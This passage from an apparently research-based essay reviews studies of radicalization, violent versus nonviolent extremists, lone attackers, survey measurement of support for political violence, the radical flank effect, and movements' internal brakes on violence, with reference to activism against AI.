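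*Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States (PIRUS)* is the largest known American database of this kind. It covers more than 3,500 violent and nonviolent extremists from 1948 to 2022. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, compiled it using only public sources, such as court documents and newspaper reports. An earlier version, *Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States (PIRUS), 1948-2014*, covers 1,473 people and has 147 variables, including age, background and group membership.

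START includes most people in the database because they were arrested, indicted or convicted for unlawful behaviour with an ideological motive, including planning such behaviour. People can also qualify by joining a banned terrorist organisation, or an organisation whose leader faced charges for political violence. The database will therefore normally omit campaigners who have always obeyed the law, even if they are certain that disaster is coming.

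PIRUS must also be missing many peaceful lawbreakers, probably including most of the people police arrested at abortion clinic blockades. Shootings get more press coverage than sit-ins, so the proportion of violent people in PIRUS is a poor estimate of the proportion in any movement.

### Violent friends and peaceful friends

Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski (2016), in *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism*, compared the violent and nonviolent offenders among 1,496 people in PIRUS. Violent crimes included murder, assault, armed robbery and kidnapping, while nonviolent ones included money laundering and tax fraud for a cause. They classed 62% of the sample as violent.

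The researchers were testing the theory that people who have failed or been rejected want to feel that they matter again, and that violence for a cause can seem to offer this, so they looked for failure at work and trouble in relationships. They also recorded whether each offender had a close friend, partner or relative involved in radical activity, and whether that activity was legal, illegal but nonviolent, or violent.

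Offenders with a violent extremist friend were more likely to be violent themselves than those whose friends were nonviolent. Compared with that first group, the odds of being violent were 0.42 times as high for offenders whose friends broke the law without violence, and 0.45 times as high for those whose friends kept to legal activity. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. If 70% of offenders with violent friends were violent, for example, an odds ratio of 0.42 would mean that about 50% of those with peaceful lawbreaking friends were. Radical relatives made no measurable difference. The pattern for partners resembled the one for friends but was weak enough to be due to chance.

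Having radical friends does not by itself seem to push people towards violence, because offenders whose radical friends were peaceful were less often violent. The Leiden project similarly found that membership of an extremist group often made an attack less likely.

Offenders with no radical friend were about as likely to be violent as those with violent friends. Jasko and colleagues suggest that isolation deepens a person's sense of not mattering. But this is weak evidence that isolated believers are especially dangerous, because the group with no radical friend could include people with plenty of ordinary friends. The group was also small, with about 21 people, or 3% of the 708 whose friendships the researchers could establish.

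Expulsion from a group also didn't have the expected association with violence. Expelled people were, if anything, slightly less likely to be violent, though the difference could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that expulsion cuts people off from others who approve of violence, but admit they thought of this explanation afterwards. Paul Hill's church and Stop AI both rejected violence, so expulsion from them may have had the opposite effect. An average across all kinds of groups can't show what happened in either case.

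Personal failure had a clearer association with violence. One scale combined unemployment, work history and social class, and the odds of violence were 4.3 times as high at its worst end as at its best. Adjusting for age, education, criminal record and other differences reduced the figure to 2.8. People with trouble in both romantic relationships and friendships had 2.5 times the odds of people with trouble in neither, or 3.5 times after the same adjustments. This gives some support to the personal crisis explanation. But poverty and years of irregular work are lasting conditions, so they can't explain why someone attacks in a particular month.

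### What the files leave out

The researchers had no information about friends for 53% of the sample, about relationship trouble for 76%, or about radical relatives for 80%. They estimated the missing values 25 times from everything else in the files and combined the results. Reassuringly, treating every gap as a "no" produced the same pattern. But the gaps may not be random. Reporters search a killer's past for divorces and lost jobs, while someone who commits tax fraud may get one paragraph in a local newspaper. That difference in coverage alone could make violent offenders look more troubled than nonviolent ones.

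The figures also don't show that friends cause violence. Someone who already favours violence may look for friends who agree. People can't choose their relatives in this way, which might explain why friends mattered in the data and relatives did not. An offender's violent friends can also be his accomplices, as when police arrest a man with two fellow bombers. However, Munson's interviews with anti-abortion activists suggest that friendships often come before firm beliefs.

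The study did not measure how strongly anyone believed in a cause. The researchers took an offender's crime or membership as proof of commitment and did not assess how much each person had read or heard in favour of violence, so they cannot say whether ties matter more than beliefs. A reporter can find out who shared a flat with a bomber, but will struggle to learn how sure either of them was, a year before the attack, that disaster was coming.

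There were also too few single-issue offenders to say much about them. Jasko and colleagues mention only a "small number of cases" outside their three main groups (the far left, the far right and Islamists) and give no separate results for them. START now lists single-issue extremists as a fourth group. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) reports that later research by LaFree and others again found more unemployment among violent extremists than among nonviolent ones. That research apparently uses largely the same American files, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

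### Approving of violence and committing it

Wolfowicz and colleagues carried out a meta-analysis of 127 studies, combining their results into one estimate for each factor. The studies included 206 samples from 20 wealthy democracies. Of these, 108 measured only attitudes, meaning support for political violence or excuses for it, and 61 measured only whether people said they were willing to take part. Just 12 measured only violent acts, and another ten measured acts along with attitudes or intentions.

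The reviewers express each result as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Zero means no relationship, and a negative number means people with more of the factor tend to be less violent. If half the people in a sample have violent friends and half are violent themselves, a correlation of 0.30 means that 65% of those with violent friends are violent, compared with 35% of the others. The reviewers call correlations below 0.10 very small and those from 0.30 to 0.50 moderate.

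The table gives some of the factors for which they could estimate both relationships.

| Factor | Correlation with approving of violence | Correlation with violent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling a duty to obey the law | −0.55 | −0.22 |
| Thrill-seeking | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Criminal record | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Low self-control | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Authoritarian or fundamentalist outlook | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Delinquent or radical friends | 0.17 | 0.30 |
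| Being male | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.19 |

Friends and unemployment are more closely tied to committing political violence than to approving of it, while a person's general outlook is more closely tied to approval. An unemployed man is hardly more likely than anyone else to approve of political violence, but he is somewhat more likely to commit it. This is roughly what one would expect if the beliefs are widespread and circumstances help determine who acts on them.

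The full lists of correlates differ even more. The strongest correlates of approving of violence include other opinions, such as seeing opponents as less than human (0.43) and thinking one's own group superior (0.34), while those of violent acts include facts about a person's life, such as earlier prison terms (0.63) and a recent job loss (0.37). Some of this contrast comes from the research methods. People who give one harsh answer to a questionnaire tend to give others, whereas researchers studying terrorists often have only a file, which will mention prison but seldom how the person saw his opponents.

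Approval of violence and having delinquent or radical friends had the same correlation with violent acts, 0.30. This is the closest these data come to a direct comparison of belief and personal ties. The figure for approval comes partly from surveys in which people reported their own violence, and the reviewers also counted acts well short of terrorism. That figure might be quite different for killings.

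Expecting a catastrophe is also different from approving of violence, and none of the factors measures it directly. The closest is the belief that a powerful rival group threatens the survival of one's own. This belief correlated at 0.35 with approving of violence and 0.26 with willingness to commit it, but the review had no estimate for violent acts. The 

closest factor to a moral equivalence claim is moral neutralisation, the habit of finding justifications for wrongdoing. It correlated at 0.32 with approval and 0.36 with willingness, again with no estimate for violent acts.

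The data here give little support to the idea that closed political channels lead to violence. People who thought they had no political influence were barely more likely to approve of violence (the correlation between perceived influence and approval was −0.05, which may be due to chance). However, in the survey of American voters around the 2024 election, feeling ignored mattered mainly in combination with anger, an effect that a simple correlation can miss.

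Commitment to a cause had a fairly strong correlation with willingness to use violence (0.43), and so did the intention to take part in lawful activism (0.44). Both measures are hard to use for picking out dangerous members, because the hardest-working volunteers in a peaceful campaign would also score high. Distinguishing between two kinds of passion may be more useful. Obsessive passion, which consumes a person's life or identity, had a correlation of 0.50 with willingness to use violence, compared with 0.16 for passion that fits in with the rest of a person's life. But even for obsessive passion, the reviewers had no estimate for violent acts.

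Most of the studies measured everything at a single point in time, so they can't show which came first. Estimates for more than half of the factors linked to violent acts varied greatly between studies. None of the ideological categories covers single-issue movements. The reviewers add that fewer than 1% of people with radical beliefs ever commit radical violence.

### Attackers who act alone

People who attack alone matter particularly here because they act without partners or anyone's approval. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) covers 119 lone-actor terrorists, including some who planned attacks but did not carry them out. In 79% of cases other people knew of the person's extremist beliefs, and in 64% family or friends knew that he intended to commit an attack. RUSI (2016), a British defence think tank, similarly found that the 120 lone actors in its European database had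 often announced their intentions.

According to a summary of the 2014 study on the website Radicalisation Research, the attackers had no uniform profile. Many, but not all, were isolated, and they rarely acted on impulse. Many had also taken part in the activities of a wider movement, so having contacts in a movement does not prevent a lone attack. Some of the people who knew of a plan did not believe it or did nothing.

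The figure of 64% probably overstates how often attackers give themselves away. A plotter who tells his sister is more likely to come to police attention, and so to end up in a study, than one who tells nobody and later changes his mind. Researchers also read old remarks knowing what happened next, so a remark that sounded like a joke at the time can look like a threat after an attack.

Mental illness is more common among lone attackers than among members of terrorist groups. A review by the Combating Terrorism Center cites research in which 40% of lone actors had a mental disorder, against just over 5% of people who attacked in pairs and less than 3% of group members. Lone attackers differ much less from the general population. *Personal Characteristics of Lone-Actor Terrorists*, by de Roy van Zuijdewijn and Bakker, found a reported disorder in 35% of lone attackers in Europe and put the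 rate in the general population at 27%. The figure for group members is suspiciously low. If the 27% rate is right, either terrorist groups turn away nearly everyone with a disorder or few people look carefully for illness in their members.

Better records support at least the direction of the difference. *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* uses specialists' risk assessments of 143 people sentenced between 1983 and 2021, so its results depend less on what journalists chose to report. The 44 who attacked alone and the 20 who attacked in pairs were significantly more likely to have mental health problems than the 79 who attacked in groups.

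Clemmow and colleagues also found that unemployment, prison records and diagnosed mental disorders were more common among lone attackers than in the general public. Much the same factors stand out in the meta-analysis, which included this study.

The 2014 study found that single-issue attackers differ from other lone attackers. Mental illness may be part of the difference. A HuffPost account of research on lone offenders reports that those with a mental illness were more likely to focus on a single issue. This may be because a person who is ill fixes on one grievance, or because a movement with one vivid cause attracts people in distress. Investigators may also be quicker to describe a confused man's motive as a single issue, because he has no wider political programme for them to name. Norman Mayer and Robert Dear would probably both count as single-issue lone attackers.

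### What a warning sign is worth in a large movement

Suppose a movement has 100,000 members, five of whom will attack someone. Four of those five show a particular sign, perhaps a recent job loss, but so do 10% of all members. Searching for that sign would flag about 10,000 people, of whom only four, or 0.04%, would attack. It would also miss the fifth attacker.

A flagged member is 36 times as likely to attack as an unflagged one (4 in 10,000 against 1 in 90,000), which makes this an excellent warning sign by most standards. Yet 2,499 of every 2,500 flagged members will never hurt anybody.

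The same sign would correlate much more strongly with violence in a study of offenders that compared equal numbers of attackers and peaceful members. If 80% of the attackers and 10% of the peaceful members had it, the correlation would be about 0.70, compared with less than 0.02 in the whole movement. The correlation is higher only because attackers make up a larger proportion of the people being compared. An organiser therefore can't use the correlations in the meta-analysis to estimate how likely any member is to become violent.

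Combining signs helps less than one might hope. Suppose a second sign is just as common and unrelated to the first. About 1,000 members would have both, and roughly three of them would attack. The list would be a tenth as long, but more than 99% of the people on it would still not be attackers, and it would now miss two of the five attackers.

A sign is much more useful if peaceful members hardly ever show it. If four of the five attackers told a friend that they meant to kill someone, and only six other people in the movement ever said such a thing in earnest, then four of the ten people who said it would be attackers. Studies of lone attackers suggest that four out of five is realistic, but the figure of six is a guess, because nobody has counted how many peaceful campaigners say such things.

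## Experiments and surveys on rhetoric, violence and public support

In a late 2025 survey of 5,735 Americans by the research institute PRRI, 53% said that harsh and violent language in politics contributes a lot to violence in society, and 67% blamed leaders who fail to condemn their own followers' violent rhetoric. Experiments that vary the message can help test whether the public is right. Files on offenders can't, because nobody knows what an attacker would have done after hearing a milder message.

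### Fighting words

In 2010 Nathan Kalmoe, then a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, showed people advertisements for candidates for the US House of Representatives. In one version a candidate would "fight hard" for the economy, and in another he would "work hard". Kalmoe then asked the participants about political violence, including whether "a few well-aimed bullets" could fix some of the problems people have with government. He published the results in a journal in 2014.

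*Violent political rhetoric fuels violent attitudes* (Wadley, 2011) describes three experiments, two with national samples of 412 and 512 adults and one with 384 college students. In all three, violent political rhetoric raised support for violence among people who were already aggressive in everyday life. In the second national sample, the change was significant only among aggressive young adults. Among the students, the candidate's party, Republican or Democratic, made no difference.

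If this is right, an organiser who tested a slogan on typical volunteers would see no harm in it, because only a minority react badly. But the sample of 512 can't have included many aggressive young adults, and "fight" is an overused metaphor unrelated to disaster. A real catastrophe warning also gives people a reason to be alarmed, so its effect could be much larger or different in kind.

Kalmoe's Good Authority article *A surprising number of Americans endorse violence against the government. Here’s why* (2015) compares other influences. The most aggressive people were 32 points more likely to support violence than the least aggressive. People who doubted that elections make the government pay attention were 12 points more supportive than those with the most faith in elections, which gives some support to the closed-channels explanation.

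### Certainty as something people look for

*The road to extremism* (Webber, Babush and colleagues, 2018), the study that psychologists cite most readily on certainty, examined loss of significance, the feeling of being ashamed, humiliated or demeaned. The researchers proposed that this feeling makes people want closure, a definite answer that ends doubt, and that extremist ideologies appeal because they offer one. They surveyed political extremists in prisons in the Philippines and Sri Lanka, then ran two experiments with Americans. In the experiments, people who were made to feel less significant reported a greater need for closure, and that need went with more extreme politics, according to ISSEP's *Living on the Edge*. The study did not test the effects of certainty framing.

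In these results, humiliation comes first and the desire for certainty follows, so they support the personal crisis explanation at least as well as they support certainty framing. They also suggest that observers could misjudge a movement that makes confident forecasts. If such forecasts attract people who already feel humiliated, the movement may end up with more troubled members even if its forecasts radicalise nobody.

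The experimenters used random assignment to change how significant people felt, which tests only the first half of the chain, from that feeling to the need for closure. They did not separately change the need for closure, so its link to extremism is still a correlation. Holding extreme political views is also different from approving of violence.

Neither Kalmoe nor Webber's team compared people who read a confident forecast with people who read a hedged one, which would have tested certainty framing directly.

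### Moral conviction and the sense that others agree

Mooijman, Hoover and colleagues come closer to the moral equivalence explanation in *Moralization in social networks and the emergence of violence during protests* (2018). They argue that people become more willing to accept violence over an issue once they see it as a matter of right and wrong, but that people sometimes also need to believe others share their moral view.

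Their first evidence came from the 2015 Baltimore protests that followed the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man whom police had arrested. The team used software to identify tweets with moral language. *When protests turn violent*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that such tweets were more common on days with violent protests and that their hourly frequency predicted later arrests. According to Rice Business, each one-unit rise in moral tweets over four hours was associated with a 0.25 rise in arrests.

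Arrests are a rough measure of violence because they also depend on how many officers are present and what orders they have. Tweets that come before arrests may not have caused them. If a crowd gathers at a police station at six o'clock, people will tweet about injustice at once, and arrests might follow at nine even if no one had tweeted.

The researchers therefore added experiments, each with more than 200 people. Participants read a paragraph about the 2017 clashes in Charlottesville, Virginia, over the removal of Confederate monuments, then answered questions about violence against far-right protesters. The surer they were that many others shared their views, the more willing they were to consider violence, according to USC Dornsife's *Social media posts may signal whether a protest will become violent*. Many Americans find violence against far-right marchers unusually easy to approve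 of, so the effect might be weaker if the target were a scientist or a company director.

This may help explain why so many people who call abortion murder have never hurt anyone, but only if agreement means agreement about tactics. A blockader in 1993 could be almost certain that everyone around him thought abortion was murder, but most of them also thought it wrong to kill doctors. On the participants' questionnaires he would have reported a high level of agreement, so by this theory he should have been dangerous. The experiments measured agreement about the issue, which differs from agreement about force in a movement with a firm rule against violence. Paul Hill, by contrast, had 33 co-signers who agreed with him about both the issue and the use of force.

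### Belief in a harmful technology

On 10 April 2020, while people in Britain were setting fire to phone masts, the psychologists Jolley and Paterson surveyed 601 British residents online for *Pylons ablaze* (2020). They asked respondents how strongly they believed that 5G was linked to Covid-19, how angry they felt and how paranoid they were. They also showed respondents a news report about the fires and asked whether the events were justified and whether the respondents might do something similar.

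Believers were much more likely to call the fires justified. Belief and justification were each rated from 1 to 7, and each extra point of belief was associated with 0.44 more points of justification. If that held along the whole scale, the firmest believers would score about 2.6 points higher than the firmest sceptics. Belief was also associated with willingness to take part, but less strongly (0.19 points for each point of belief).

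Anger, the proposed explanation for this, accounted for only 0.01 of the 0.44 points, or roughly 2%. Its role was largest among the most paranoid people, but it was small for them too. Part of the reason may be that the question asked about people's mood at that moment, and a person can be furious with phone companies without feeling angry when asked.

Hardly anyone said they would act. The average willingness to do what the arsonists had done was 1.23 out of 7, and for a list of five violent responses it was 1.04, almost the lowest possible score. Burning a mast damages property, so approving of the fires doesn't imply approving of attacks on engineers. Because the survey took place only once, it can't show whether the belief led people to excuse arson or whether an existing dislike of authority led them to both.

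Of everything the researchers measured about these people, belief that a technology kills correlated most strongly with excusing attacks on it. That belief correlated much less strongly with willingness to take part in attacks, which a movement's critics tend to conflate with excusing them.

### Hopelessness

*Explaining Radical Group Behavior* (2011) found that people who thought their group's action could work were more inclined towards ordinary protest, such as demonstrations and petitions, and less inclined towards action that breaks society's rules, including violence. Nicole Tausch and colleagues surveyed 332 German students during protests against tuition fees, 156 Muslims in India and 466 Muslims in Britain.

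Anger was strongly associated with ordinary protest but weakly or not at all with rule-breaking protest, which was associated with contempt. This fits the 5G survey, where anger played a tiny role. An angry person may still want the other side to change, while someone who feels contempt has given up on them.

These are correlations too, and the students and British Muslims had grievances very different from a forecast of extinction. But the result is relevant to how people word warnings. Adding "and Congress won't listen" to "we have five years" leaves the forecast unchanged but gives people a reason to think lawful action is useless. Sam Kirchner reportedly complained that his movement was too slow just before he gave up on nonviolence, and the Nuclear Freeze, which always had another petition or vote to offer, stayed peaceful. Neither case proves that losing faith in lawful action leads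 to violence. Surveys of people who are already protesting will also miss most of those who stayed home because they felt hopeless.

### No study yet on fear of AI

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether people who expect AI to cause human extinction are more likely to support violence. The closest evidence is the survey that GNET cites, which found a link between support for political violence and fear of technology in general.

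*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after an event at Harvard, asking among other things whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll that used the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Surveying the same people before and after they hear a warning would also be a cheap way to study how it affects attitudes to violence, especially if a comparison group heard a talk on another topic.

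Violent posts online are weak evidence of which fears matter, because the people who post threats don't represent any wider group. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) describes a small but growing number of violent comments about AI. The most common threat was to sabotage data centres, and the surrounding complaints were mostly about electricity prices, the concentration of wealth and officials who seemed not to care. Surveys limited to fears of extinction would miss most of these complaints.

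### Why polls overstate support for violence

News reports have said that as many as two in five Americans support political violence. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of that figure to respondents who paid little attention to the questions.

A widely used question, which Kalmoe devised with the political scientist Lilliana Mason, asks how far it is justified for one's own party to use violence. The possible answers are "not at all", "a little", "a moderate amount", "a lot" and "a great deal". Researchers count all but the first as support. A bored respondent who picks at random will therefore seem to support violence four times out of five. If 31% of a sample answered that way and nobody in it supported violence, the poll would still report:

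0.31 × 0.8 = 24.8%

Right after reading a short news story, 31% of people in the team's first experiment could not say in which state it had taken place.

Four experiments, with about 4,900 people in all, measured support for partisan violence. In one, 1,023 people read an invented story about a murder in Iowa, and those who remembered the state were counted as attentive. When the story gave the killer a political motive, 34% of inattentive readers called the shooting justified, compared with 4% of attentive readers. Of the attentive readers, 99% wanted the killer charged. The median estimate of support for partisan violence across the experiments was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in earlier polls.

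Excluding inattentive respondents could also exclude some real supporters. To account for this, the team calculated that, on generous assumptions, support would be at most 6.9%. Three of them, Tyler, Grimmer and Westwood, returned to the problem in *A Statistical Framework to Engage the Problem of Disengaged Survey Respondents* (2024), where they noted that researchers still don't agree on how to use attention checks.

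Careless answers also distort which traits appear linked to support for violence. People who click at random score high on questions about both aggression and violence, so the two appear closely linked. Support for violence was 82 points higher among the most aggressive people than among the least aggressive when the whole sample answered the old question, but 20 points higher when attentive people answered a more precise one.

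That should lower confidence in the 32-point gap that Kalmoe found in 2010, although he used different questions then. It matters less for his experiments, because random assignment puts about as many careless people in the "fight" group as in the "work" group. People who aren't reading can't react to a verb, so carelessness would normally make the effect of wording look smaller than it is. In a published reply, Kalmoe and Mason objected that both teams' tests show violent views varying with the partisan context, so a generally aggressive temperament can't fully explain those views.

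Vague questions inflate estimates of support for political violence, even when respondents read them carefully. In September 2025 the political scientist Ryan Kennedy used a YouGov question to ask 502 Americans whether it is "ever justified" for citizens to resort to violence for political goals. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking of. Kennedy's *Support for Violence in the U.S* reports that 14.5% had said violence can sometimes be justified, but many of them meant the American Revolution, the French resistance to the Nazis or some future military takeover. Only 15 people, or 3% of the sample, had the present-day United States in mind.

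Kennedy calls these results preliminary. An AI model sorted the answers, though he read the interviews himself. People may retreat from an unpopular opinion when somebody questions them about it. The interview may also have changed minds. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), published by Kennedy's own institute, Ohio State's IDEA, reports that opinions became more polarised once people had clarified what they meant.

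For catastrophe warnings, the conditions people placed on violence matter more than the headline figure. Of the 73 people who said violence could be justified, 63 described it as a last resort, typically against severe oppression when no legal route was left. They reject violence today because they think those conditions don't hold. Someone who came to believe that a company was about to kill everyone, and that no court or legislature would stop it, might think the conditions had been met.

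### The American baseline

Measured support for political violence depends heavily on the wording of the questions. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* reports that in 2024, 26.2% of respondents thought violence usually or always justifiable for at least one of 17 political aims. Asking about 17 aims raises the total. If every respondent had an independent 2% chance of ticking the wrong box on each question, 29% would do so at least once.

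More specific questions give much lower figures. Verasight's *Views on political violence* (2026) asked 504 adults in May 2026 about physical assault, and YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026) asked 1,115 citizens a few days earlier about politicians who call for violence.

| What people agreed with | Source and date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Violence is justified for at least one of 17 aims | *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, 2024 figure | 26% |
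| "Patriots" may have to resort to violence to save the country | PRRI, late 2025 | About 20% |
| Violence for political goals is sometimes justified | Kennedy, September 2025 | 14.5% |
| Assault is acceptable for a cause I agree with | Verasight, May 2026 | 7% |
| Assault is acceptable for a cause I disagree with | Verasight, May 2026 | 6% |
| Killing an opponent who is a clear danger to the country is justified | PRRI, late 2025 | 5% |
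| Politicians may sometimes call for violence against their enemies | YouGov, April 2026 | 5% |
| Violence is justified in the United States now | Kennedy, September 2025 | 3% |

Almost as many people accepted assault for causes they opposed as for causes they supported, though sincere supporters of violence should care which side commits it. Some respondents may tolerate violence in general, but a good part of the 6% or 7% acceptance rate is probably noise.

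A reasonable baseline is that about 3% to 5% of American adults approve of serious political violence. Of these survey questions, the PRRI question about killing is the closest to the situation of someone who fears AI, because it describes an opponent who endangers the whole country. Older people were more likely to completely reject such a killing (84% of those over 64, compared with 59% of those under 30).

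Opposition has also softened. *Are Democrats growing more accepting of political violence?* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that the share who "completely disagree" with the statement about patriots fell from 57% in December 2022 to 41% in December 2025. Most of those who moved shifted only to "mostly disagree". Random clicking can't easily explain this change unless respondents have become steadily more careless, so polls may measure trends in opinion more reliably than the level of support at any one time.

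### Does violence help the cause?

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that statistics show violent factions losing, and his readers asked which statistics. The best known are in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About half of the nonviolent campaigns and about a quarter of the violent ones succeeded.

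Those campaigns wanted to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. Nonviolent ones tended to win because they attracted far more people, and because soldiers and officials eventually refused to obey orders. A campaign against animal experiments or AI has no army to win over. It wants a law or a concession from a company, and it can get part of what it asks for. The violent campaigns in the data were also mostly armed insurgencies with thousands of fighters, so their failure rate is weak evidence of what a single firebomb or a string of arsons would achieve. Groups may also take up arms where peaceful protest has no chance, in which case the violent campaigns faced harder odds from the start.

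Experiments on public opinion apply better to single-issue movements. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments on causes including animal rights and opposition to abortion. In all six, people supported a movement less when its members blocked highways, vandalised property or did something similarly extreme. In five, they also supported the cause itself less.

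The radical flank effect is the help or harm that a movement's radicals bring to its moderates. Moderates might look guilty by association, or they might look reasonable by comparison. History is a poor guide to the effect because radicals sometimes turn to violence when moderates are already winning, which makes it look as if the violence helped. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, quote an earlier warning that historical research on the effect reflects "biases of case selection and context".

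Two online experiments involved 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about one animal rights group and then about a second, which was always the same peaceful organisation. For some participants, the first group held marches and teach-ins. For others, its members blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. The second experiment did the same with climate groups. In that experiment, the radical group's members damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

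| Average support | After moderate tactics | After radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| First animal rights group (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.94 | 2.99 |
| Peaceful animal rights group (scale of 1 to 7) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Peaceful climate group (scale of 0 to 100) | 69.3 | 73.2 |

Support for the peaceful groups rose, and participants were also more willing to sign a petition or attend an event for the climate group. The radicals' tactics caused the increase. Demanding an end to all fossil fuels within a year, instead of a fifteen-year phase-out, did not increase support for the moderates. The gain was small, and in the animal rights experiment the radical group lost about four times as much support as the peaceful one gained.

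The two teams' results on support for the cause itself conflict, even though the teams share two authors. Simpson and his co-authors found no change in support for climate policy or in plans to eat less meat, whereas in most of the earlier experiments, extreme protest reduced support for the cause. The presence of a respectable alternative might explain the difference, since someone disgusted by one group can still back the issue through another.

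Campaigners would be unwise to count on this effect after a real attack. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast more likely. No one tried to persuade participants that the groups were the same, and the radicals they read about killed nobody. After the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, commentators called the suspect a PauseAI activist within days. Simpson and colleagues expect that kind of linking to shrink the benefit and, in extreme cases, to reverse it.

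Evidence from outside the laboratory points the same way for milder tactics. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (*Nature Sustainability*, 2024) surveyed about 1,400 Britons before and after a week of motorway protests by Just Stop Oil. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental group. The protests were disruptive but nonviolent, so the survey doesn't show how people would respond to a shooting.

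This research suggests that violence hurts public support for those who commit it, but does not show that it always hurts support for the wider movement. Winning public support is also only one way for a movement to succeed, as shown by the companies that abandoned Huntingdon Life Sciences after threats.

### From an answer to an attack

Westwood and his co-authors estimate that about 3% of American adults, or eight million people, support political violence. They also cite a count of 48 incidents of such violence in the United States in 2019. Even their low estimate of support would mean roughly 150,000 supporters for each incident. A message that doubled the number of supporters therefore might or might not produce more attackers.

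Surveys are also very unlikely to include the people who commit the violence. If a hundred of Britain's roughly 53 million adults burned phone masts in the spring of 2020, a random sample of 601 would have about one chance in 900 of including any of them. Jolley and Paterson were almost certainly studying people who would never burn a mast, and applying their results to arsonists requires assuming that the same things influence both groups. Kalmoe's experiments give some reason to doubt that, since aggressive people reacted to a word that didn't affect others.

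Public approval of violence could still matter even if the people who approve never act on it. The document that police say Daniel Moreno-Gama was carrying referred to leading by example, and an attacker with that aim needs an audience. The Soufan Center found a limited but noticeable number of messages supporting him after his arrest, far fewer than Luigi Mangione had received.

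## How movements set and enforced limits on their members

Organisers can decide who may act in the group's name and what those people may do, though they can't choose who hears a warning. Organisers of the Clamshell Alliance, Earth First! and Greenpeace all made such decisions in the 1970s and 1980s or soon after, and each time some objectors left.

### Five kinds of brake

In *The internal brakes on violent escalation*, Busher, Holbrook and Macklin classify the ways members hold each other back by the reasoning behind them. Their typology has five categories, divided into twenty narrower ones.

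- Strategic brakes concern what works. Veterans of Algeria's civil war warned other jihadists that excessive violence would cost them public support.
- Moral brakes concern what is right. In 2013 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's leader, issued guidelines that named groups of people whom fighters could not attack unless specific conditions were met.
- Ego maintenance brakes depend on how members see themselves. British animal liberationists often compared themselves to Gandhi and Martin Luther King, and a letter bomb doesn't fit that picture. Militants replied that the campaigners for women's votes had used some violence.
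- Outgroup definition brakes depend on whom members count as the enemy. Some far-right activists in Britain distinguished left-wing street fighters from people who merely sold left-wing newspapers, and a few went through a moral crisis after attacking the sellers.
- Organisational brakes come from how a group is set up. Militants founded the magazine *Arkangel* to unite the animal liberation movement, and moderates then used its pages to argue against violence.

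The researchers chose three movements that differed as much as possible: jihadists between 2005 and 2016, the British extreme right in the 1990s, and British animal liberation from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. In each, they looked for occasions when members warned against violence beyond what the group already used, tried to stop it, or criticised or punished it afterwards. By this definition, a jihadist who wanted to kill only soldiers could be restraining the group. The researchers grouped similar occasions, compared the groupings with the cases and with earlier research, and went through fifteen versions of the scheme.

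The scheme passed their test because its vocabulary could describe restraint in all three movements. The test was modest, since they had built the scheme from the same three cases, and they did not try to measure whether any brake worked. Frequent arguments against violence may mean that most members oppose it, but they may also mean that someone in the group has started pressing for it.

### How the brakes work and fail

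*How the "Internal Brakes" on Violent Escalation Work and Fail* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2021) describes several ways groups can restrain their own members from violence. Leaders can make rules and punish those who break them. They can change how members see the struggle, for instance by persuading them that the public is on their side. They can also make violence harder by not acquiring weapons, and make the alternatives easier by training people in other skills.

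Movements can also limit militancy by letting members back out without losing face. Late in the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, when many activists feared prison, talk of winning over the public gave them a respectable reason to give up militant tactics. Few activists would admit to this in a memoir, so it may be more common than the evidence suggests.

The researchers found many rules but few punishments. Leaders of loose movements have few ways to punish members, and a party leader whose members can join a rival has to be careful about punishing them. Punishment also tends to happen in private, where researchers can't see it.

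Many rules forbid violence only until some condition is met. Members of the British jihadist group Al-Muhajiroun had long avoided direct involvement in terrorism, but when Islamic State declared a caliphate, they decided the situation had changed and embraced terrorism. Such rules are especially risky in a movement that predicts a catastrophe, because if force is acceptable as a last resort, every missed deadline and defeated bill gives an impatient member another reason to think the time has come.

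The British National Party (BNP), a far-right party, set up Combat 18 to protect its activists from anti-fascists. When the party's leaders turned to elections in the 1990s, they banned the group. Combat 18 then became more violent because the moderates no longer had much influence over it. Busher and colleagues suggest that the ban may have backfired, or at least moved the violence elsewhere. Much of the violence targeted rivals within the far right, and the group collapsed after a murder among its own members.

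Condemnation after an attack may also limit later ones. Readers of animal liberation magazines wrote in disgust after the car bombs of 1990, and the researchers note that nobody used that type of device again. But people calling themselves the Justice Department were sending letter bombs within a few years, so the condemnation may have ended one tactic but not attempts to injure people.

People sometimes hold back from violence without any intervention by organisers. In 1984 Kerry Noble, a leader of an American far-right group, was about to bomb a Kansas City church he considered a "gay church". He hesitated, looked at the people around him, saw that they were much like himself, and gave up the plan.

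### The Clamshell Alliance and the fence

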